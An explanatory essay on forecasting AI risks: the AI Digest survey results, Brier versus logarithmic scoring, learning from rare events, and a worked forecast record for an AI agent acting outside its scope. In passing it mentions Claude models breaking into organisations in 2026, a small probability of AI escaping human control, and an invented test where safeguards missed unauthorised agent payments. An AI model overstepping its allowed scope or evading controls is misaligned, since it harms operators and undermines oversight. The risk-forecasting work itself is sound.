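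The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey gave people an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she must have reached $17 billion by multiplying that figure by the growth she expected. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that would still have given only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

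People could also give 80% confidence ranges. The share of ranges that contained the result was lowest for revenue, at 58%, and highest for SWE-bench Verified, at 87%. Across all seven questions it was about 77%, close to the ideal 80% and much better than Carlini's visitors did on his programming question. But only about four in ten respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones. The 906 ranges were also scored against just seven results, so one more surprise like revenue would have noticeably lowered the overall share.

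There were also problems with the survey's resolution criteria. Forecasters predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its rating system and dropped one of the four, persuasion. A month later, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons undecided as well, because OpenAI now rated that danger differently. In the final results, it counts as a yes. The forecasters' median probability was 30%, their worst miss on the ratings, and it would not have been scored if the question had been left undecided. A rule for what happens if the company changes its scale would have settled this in advance.

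According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard because he made the final decisions and chose the scoring method. Anonymity removed any public reward for favouring himself, although he still knew what he had predicted.

### Two ways to score a probability

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the United States Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by writing down something they didn't believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what people now call the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. If *p* is a probability, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then for *n* forecasts

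Brier score = sum of (*p* − *o*)² / *n*.

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large.)

Suppose someone records ten failure scenarios, gives each a 10% chance, and one of them happens. The score is

(0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.090.

Suppose a forecaster records ten failure scenarios, gives each a 10% probability, and one of them happens. The forecaster's Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, is 0.09. It would have been 0.098 with 1% for each scenario and 0.25 with 50%. Lower scores are better, and 10% scores best here because it matches the fraction of scenarios that happened.

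This rule rewards people for writing down the probability they actually believe. If someone believes that an event has a 10% chance, their expected score for writing down *p* is 0.09 + (*p* − 0.1)², which is lowest when *p* is 0.1. Exaggerating or playing down the risk worsens their expected score.

In the AI Digest survey, the median forecasts on the three resolved questions about danger ratings were 60%, 65% and 30%, and all three events happened. The Brier score is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to show that the forecasters had no skill, but the result is worse than it looks if we only count that two of the three forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

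The Brier score penalizes forecasters lightly for underestimating rare harms. The 1% forecaster thought failures were ten times rarer than they turned out to be, yet scored only 9% worse than the 10% forecaster. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) gives a more extreme case. If an event happens one time in ten, someone who always says 0% will average 0.100, while someone who always says 25% will average 0.1125. The first forecaster gets the better (lower) score despite calling a fairly common event impossible. Jewson would abandon the Brier score for this reason.

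He prefers a score based on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The logarithmic score is the average of these logarithms, with the sign reversed here so that lower is better:

| Probability given to each of ten scenarios | Brier score if one happens | Logarithmic score if one happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

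The 1% forecaster now scores 44% worse than the 10% forecaster, instead of 9% worse. Almost all of that forecaster's penalty comes from the one scenario that happened, which adds −ln(0.01) = 4.6 to the total before averaging. Someone who had given it 0% would have an infinitely bad score, however accurate their later forecasts were.

*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, for independent events, the logarithmic score measures how probable the forecaster thought the whole set of outcomes was. The 10% forecaster gave this set of outcomes a probability of 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 3.9%, and the 1% forecaster gave it 0.01 × 0.99⁹ = 0.9%. The outcomes were therefore about four times as likely under the first forecast as under the second.

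Organisers sometimes cap the penalty so that one mistake can't ruin a forecaster. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that forecasters can then expect a better score by misstating their beliefs. If every probability below 0.1% counts as 0.1%, someone who believes an event has a 0.01% chance should expect a slightly better score for writing 0%. Anyone who uses a cap should set its threshold well below the smallest probability they expect to need.

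*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) recommends choosing a score to suit the purpose, with the logarithmic score where overconfidence could lead to deaths and the Brier score where overconfidence matters less. Both are easy to calculate for failure scenarios. If a forecaster does well on one and badly on the other, a few confident forecasts are probably responsible, and those are worth rereading.

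A score means little without something to compare it with, because anyone can get close to zero by listing harms that were never going to happen and assigning them low probabilities. Brier's paper included ten real forecasts of rain, which scored 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21. The forecasters knew something beyond the base rate. A risk team can likewise compare its own score with the one it would have got by giving every scenario on its list the base rate.

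### Why a clean record shows so little

Suppose a team gives twenty independent scenarios a 5% chance each, and none of them happens. The chance of this was 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 if the team was right. If the true chance of each scenario was only 1%, it was 0.99²⁰ = 0.82. Someone who started out thinking both figures equally plausible should now give 1% a probability of

0.82 / (0.82 + 0.36) = 0.69.

That is a small change after what may have been a year of waiting, and the scores don't show how small it is. When nothing happens, the team that said 1% beats the team that said 5% on both scores, and a team that said 0% beats them both. A company that chose its risk forecasters on such a record would pick whoever gave the lowest probabilities.

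Medical researchers have the same difficulty when no patient in a trial suffers a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for samples above 30: if nothing happened in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. With 60 scenarios and no events, that is about 5%. The paper also advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for the side effect. This matters for AI because two of the organisations that Claude models broke into in 2026 hadn't noticed.

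Even a large sample may not settle a question about rare events. Serafini and colleagues compared two earthquake forecasts for 10,000 combinations of place, time and magnitude. One gave each combination a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other gave it a third of that, which implies totals of about ten and three earthquakes. With 95% confidence intervals, the data favour the higher forecast only if there are more than 12 earthquakes, and the lower one only if there are fewer than two. Even if the higher forecast is exactly right, there is only about a one-in-five chance of more than 12. With 12 or fewer, it is usually too early to tell which forecast is better.

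### Getting more outcomes to learn from

A team can learn faster by also forecasting precursors, which are smaller or earlier events that would probably precede the harm. Before an AI agent causes a $10 million loss, for example, one may well cause a $100,000 loss, or insurers may start to exclude such losses from ordinary policies. Many precursors have a probability near the middle of the scale, where mistakes show up sooner. Suppose a team gives each of twenty independent precursors a 40% chance. The probability that at least 12 of them happen is 6% if the team is right, but 89% if the true chance of each is 70%.

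A forecaster who is right about precursors can still be wrong about the harm. In January 2026 Cotra gave each of five tasks, such as organising a child's birthday party, about an 80% chance of being within AI's abilities by the end of the year, and each of five harder tasks about a 20% chance. She also gave small probabilities to extreme events, including 0.5% for AI systems permanently escaping human control. In August she checked the ten tasks and judged that AI was reaching them 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

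She didn't think this required her to raise the extreme probabilities automatically. One reason was that she had chosen the tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. She also found a problem with her wording. One of the harder tasks was to write a paper that a top mathematics or computer science journal or conference would accept. By August AI had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people doubted that it could explain its results well enough for a paper. She had been thinking mostly of the mathematics, so she counted the prediction as beaten "in spirit".

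Shorter deadlines give faster feedback, but they don't increase the expected number of events. Twenty scenarios with a 5% chance each over a year become eighty quarterly forecasts of about 1.3% each, and the expected number of events is still one. With quarterly deadlines, the team has to look for evidence four times a year and can correct a badly worded question after three months. Shorter deadlines work best for precursors, several of which may resolve in a single quarter.

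Asking more people also helps. The Brier score of their average forecast can't be worse than the average of their individual Brier scores. If one person says 2% and another says 10%, and the event doesn't happen, their scores are 0.0004 and 0.0100, which average 0.0052. Their average forecast of 6% scores 0.0036. The improvement is the same size if the event does happen. Averaging makes the forecast more accurate, but there is still only one outcome to learn from.

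To get more outcomes, people need to pool scenarios that don't overlap. If twenty teams each record twenty such scenarios at 5%, about 20 of the 400 should happen if that estimate is right, compared with about four if the true rate is 1%. The two rates would rarely produce similar counts by chance, unless a common cause made many of the events happen together. The teams would have to share their records, publicly or in confidence, and companies may be reluctant to disclose a list of ways their own products could fail.

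### A record for one scenario

In this example, a risk analyst records a scenario in which an AI agent acts outside its scope and causes a large loss. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Written on | 1 December 2026 |
| Event | An AI agent acts outside the scope its operator gave it and causes a publicly attributed loss of at least $10 million |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
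| Base rate | 4% |
| Probability | 3% |
| Reasons | The four steps below |
| Resolution criteria | Yes if, by the deadline, the victim, the operator, a regulator or a court states publicly that an agent caused the loss by an act that nobody had authorised. The direct cost of one incident must be at least $10 million. News estimates don't count. Two people who made no forecast decide, and a third breaks a tie. |
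| Review | 1 March 2027, then every three months |

The analyst starts with the base rate before thinking about how the event might unfold. Over the past ten years, companies or regulators have publicly blamed ordinary automated software for 12 losses of this size, or 1.2 a year. She expects AI agents to do 3% of that kind of work during the 13 months. That gives 1.2 × 0.03 × 13/12 = 0.039, or about 4%. This estimate assumes that agents fail as often per unit of work as the older software did, which the break-ins of 2026 give some reason to doubt.

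She then estimates four steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

- **Capability, 0.95:** companies are using at least one agent that is able to cause a loss of $10 million, for example by making payments or deleting data.
- **Unauthorised act, 0.3:** such an agent tries something outside its scope that could cost that much.
- **Safeguards fail, 0.2:** no person or automatic control stops it in time.
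- **Public attribution, 0.5:** someone on the list in the resolution criteria publicly blames the agent by the deadline.

The result is

0.95 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0285, or about 3%.

This is close to the base rate, but the agreement would be more convincing if two people had made the two estimates separately. If the steps had come to 30%, the analyst would have had to find the mistake or explain why agents were so much more dangerous than earlier software.

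Leaving out the last step gives 5.7%, the chance that the loss happens at all. The record has to use the smaller figure, because nobody can score an event that stays secret. But a company deciding how much to spend on safeguards should use the larger one, since it loses the money whether or not the public finds out. People who grade published forecasts can't score secret events either. *2025 in AI predictions* judged a forecast that AI would cause a serious incident that year, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, to be "Likely false" because there was no strong indication of one.

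The 0.3 covers all the agents in use together, so it should rise as companies use more of them. The 0.2 applies if there is only one serious attempt, and would be too low if there were several.

### Revising the record

In February 2027, a security company publishes the results of an exercise, also invented for this example. Its agents attempted 50 unauthorised payments inside copies of real companies' systems, and the safeguards missed 15 of them, or 30%. The result is relevant to the third step, where the analyst had written 0.2.

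She could replace the 0.2 with 0.3, but that would throw away her reasons for the first number. The AI Digest survey shows the danger of relying too much on the latest news. While it was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath. The median forecast had been far too low before that, and afterwards it was somewhat too high. She decides instead that her original estimate deserves as much weight as 20 test cases, four of which were failures. Adding the new cases gives

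(4 + 15) / (20 + 50) = 0.27.

At the review on 1 March, three of the 13 months have also passed without any sign of a serious attempt. If the risk is spread evenly, the chance of one in the remaining ten months is 1 − 0.7^(10/13) = 0.24, down from 0.3. The new estimate is

0.95 × 0.24 × 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.031.

The exercise raised the estimated probability by about a third. Without it, the estimate would have dropped from 2.9% to 2.3% because there was less time left. Instead it rose to 3.1%, so the net change of 0.2 percentage points shows only a small part of the exercise's effect.

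The analyst keeps the original entry and adds the new figure below it, with the date and the reason. At the deadline she can score both figures, and over many records she can see whether her revisions tend to be more accurate. If a company admits in February 2028 to a $12 million loss from the previous autumn, the record still resolves as no. She should note the late admission in the record, because it suggests that her 0.5 for public attribution needs a longer deadline next time.
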